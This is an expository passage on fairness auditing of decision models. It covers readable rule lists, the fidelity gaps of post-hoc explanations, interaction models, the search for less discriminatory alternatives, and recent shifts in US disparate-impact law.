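An auditor can check a simple model by reading it or by measuring its results. Reading it takes no data. For example, the first line of the three-rule list flags every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no prior offences, but not a woman of the same age with the same record. A defence lawyer can spot this interaction between age and sex within seconds and object to it. But to find out which groups the rule works badly for, the auditor needs records of people's outcomes and group membership.

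A rule can pass the first check and fail the second. The bank's two-variable rule mentions neither sex nor age. Suppose that 60 per cent of the older women who would repay a loan live on less than $40,000 a year, compared with 20 per cent of the younger men who would repay. The rule then wrongly refuses at least 60 per cent of the older women who would repay, and a reader couldn't tell this from its wording. The diabetes model that left out race looked just as neutral but failed many Asian patients.

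Police stops are another example. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* includes rules for predicting which people stopped by New York police have a weapon. One predicts a weapon if the officer saw a suspicious object or the stop was on the transit system, and no weapon otherwise. The CORELS rules found at least 40 per cent of the weapons while selecting fewer than a quarter of the people stopped. A reader can't tell from the rules whom the police stop on the subway, and the paper did not measure racial disparities for this task.

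*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that a logistic regression on the COMPAS data was 89 per cent accurate for non-Black people and 81 per cent accurate for Black people, and concludes that the data are less informative about Black people. That may be right, but the accuracy gap alone can't establish it, because accuracy also depends on how many people in each group reoffend. If 11 per cent of one group and 19 per cent of another reoffend, a model that predicts that nobody will reoffend is 89 per cent accurate for the first group and 81 per cent accurate for the second, although it uses no information about either.

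People who read a simple model can also find problems that testing misses. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a readable model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals gave asthma patients more intensive care. A test on held-back records would have confirmed it, but doctors who read the model could see that using it to decide whom to send home would put those patients in danger.

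The gerrymandered classifier from Kearns and colleagues is another such case. Written as a rule, it has two lines: accept Black men, and accept white women. It passes every fairness test by race alone or sex alone, but nobody who read the rule would approve it. But if the rule instead used job titles and postcodes that happened to pick out the same people, a reader would probably miss the problem too.

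### Simple explanations of complex models

The bank could instead keep its complex model and publish a simple explanation of it. Suppose the model's approval rates are those in the earlier loan example, where age and sex interact and only 20 per cent of older women get a loan. If the four groups are equal in size, the best additive explanation is that being a woman lowers a person's chances by 20 points, and so does being over 60. In fact, being a woman lowers them by 10 points under the age of 60 and by 30 points above it. The explanation leaves out the interaction that a regulator would most want to know about.

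An explanation's *fidelity* is how closely it reproduces the model's predictions. A high average can hide a complete failure for a small group. If older women are 4 per cent of applicants, an explanation that matches the model for none of them but for 94 per cent of everyone else still has an overall fidelity of about 90 per cent.

Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues tested for such gaps in 2022. They trained complex models on data about finance, health care, college admissions and criminal justice, applied four popular explanation methods, and compared how closely the explanations matched the models' predictions for different groups. The explanations were significantly less faithful for some groups than for others. Training the explanations with methods designed to protect the worst-off group narrowed the gaps in some settings but not all. The team recommends telling users about any gap that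 remains.

Companies can also deliberately make explanations misleading. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, cite experiments that made the two best-known explanation tools, SHAP and LIME, hide discrimination. They conclude that no explanation added after training can certify that a model applies the same reasoning to everyone. Checking the model's decisions can't certify this either. In their example, two applicants who differ only in their protected group both get a loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other.

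These findings support Rudin's case against explanations, but they don't show that regulators should ban complex models. Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess compared the regulator's options in *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021). In their theory, a lender's goals differ slightly from the regulator's, and the regulator can take in only a limited amount of information about the lender's model. The regulator can either insist on a model simple enough to disclose in full or allow a complex model and ask for a simple description of it.

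Blattner and colleagues proved that requiring full transparency is wasteful if the complex model predicts sufficiently better and the two parties' aims are not too far apart. But a description of the model's average behaviour is generally the wrong thing to ask for, because the inputs that matter most across all applicants, such as income, may not be the ones that drive the gap between groups. If time in the current job affects few people's scores but greatly lowers those of older women, a short summary of the whole model will omit it. A regulator worried about a disparity should ask which inputs best account for it.

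They tested this on American consumer lending. Complex models under targeted oversight did better than simple, fully transparent ones, from both the lender's and the regulator's point of view. This is evidence against a blanket rule favouring simple models in lending. Rudin's own proposal is narrower: she would forbid a black box only where a readable model performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, she would require companies to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

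### Adding a few interactions

Some models are more flexible than a short checklist but still readable. One family adds up a separate curve for each feature and a small table for each of a few chosen pairs:

$$\text{score}=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{(i,j)\in P} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

Here β₀ is a starting value, and P lists the pairs that the model treats as interacting. A reader can look at each curve and table in turn. The Explainable Boosting Machine, one of the readable models that Wang and colleagues checked by group, belongs to this family.

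If P includes the pair of age and sex, the model can reproduce the 20 per cent approval rate for older women exactly. But the fitting method normally picks the pairs that most reduce the overall error. If older women are a small share of applicants, adding this pair hardly reduces that error, and the method may pick others from the thousands available. An engineer who suspects this interaction should add the pair by hand.

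A model that uses only pairs of attributes cannot capture effects that depend on three attributes together. Suppose three yes-or-no attributes divide people into eight equally large groups. The repayment rate is 60 per cent in each group with one or all three of the attributes, and 40 per cent in each group with none or two. For any two attributes, every combination then has an average repayment rate of 50 per cent. The best such model therefore predicts 50 per cent for everyone and is ten percentage points off for each group.

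Rule sets can name combinations of three or more attributes if they are allowed to be long enough. Günlük and Lawless (2021), in *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification*, build rule sets that accept anyone who meets all the conditions on at least one of several lists. A solver looks for an accurate rule set that stays within a limit on total length and keeps the largest difference between groups in the share of deserving people rejected below a chosen amount. Günlük and Lawless report that their method meets stricter fairness limits than other fair and readable classifiers, with a modest loss of accuracy.

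The protection covers only the groups someone lists. If the engineer constrains race and sex separately, the solver can still return the two-line gerrymandered rule. Listing the four combinations of race and sex instead prevents this. Longer lists bring back the problem of small groups, whose error rates may be mostly noise.

How much accuracy a simple model loses by being fair depends on the kind of fairness an engineer demands. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) adds fairness constraints to CORELS and gives examples from the COMPAS data. A list whose positive predictions had to be about equally reliable across groups was 64.2 per cent accurate. One that had to predict reoffending for similar shares of each group was 58.1 per cent accurate, only about four points better than predicting that nobody reoffends. One of the lists has a rule that applies only to women with more than three prior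 offences, but a reader can at least see that rule and ask why it is there.

### Searching for a fairer model of equal accuracy

American discrimination law gives companies a reason to compare models. Under *disparate impact* law, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms a protected group more than others. In employment cases, the worker first shows the disparity, and the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a *less discriminatory alternative*, a practice that would meet the employer's needs with a smaller disparity. Lenders have faced a similar test.

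Since many models can be almost equally accurate, a fairer alternative will often exist. The simplest way to search for one is to train many versions with different features and settings, then compare their accuracy and their gaps between groups. Failing to find a fairer version this way doesn't prove that none exists.

An advantage of simple linear models is that a lender can check whether a fairer one exists. In 2024 Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun published a method that finds the linear model with the smallest disparity among all those that meet a lender's performance requirements. It either produces a fairer linear model or proves that none exists on the given data. The proof doesn't cover more complex models, so a neural network could still have a smaller disparity than the fairest linear one.

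Any search for a fair model can also turn up one that looks fair only by chance. Suppose a bank trains 100 models that all have a true gap of ten points, and measures each gap with an independent error of typically about three points. The best-looking model will appear to have a gap of two or three points, but its gap on new applicants will still be ten. The bank therefore needs to choose a model using one set of records and test it on another.

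Eric Auerbach, Annie Liang and co-authors turned this idea into a formal test in 2024. An analyst uses part of the data to find a candidate model, then uses the rest to test whether it is fairer than the current model without being worse on accuracy or another stated goal. A significant result is evidence that the current model's disparity is unnecessary. The analyst can limit the search to one type of model, such as short rules. The team applied the test to the health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied and estimated how much of its disparate impact could be removed without losing accuracy.

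Federal support for disparate-impact claims has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid relying on the doctrine as far as the law allows. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from the rules on equal access to credit, and in December the Justice Department dropped it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The test for employers is written into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, so only Congress can repeal it, and workers can sue without an agency's support.

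The change matters especially for simple rules. If a decision rule is short, a regulator can often enforce a ban on using race or sex by reading the rule. Disparate impact is the part of the law that requires a lender or employer to measure whom a neutral-looking rule turns away.
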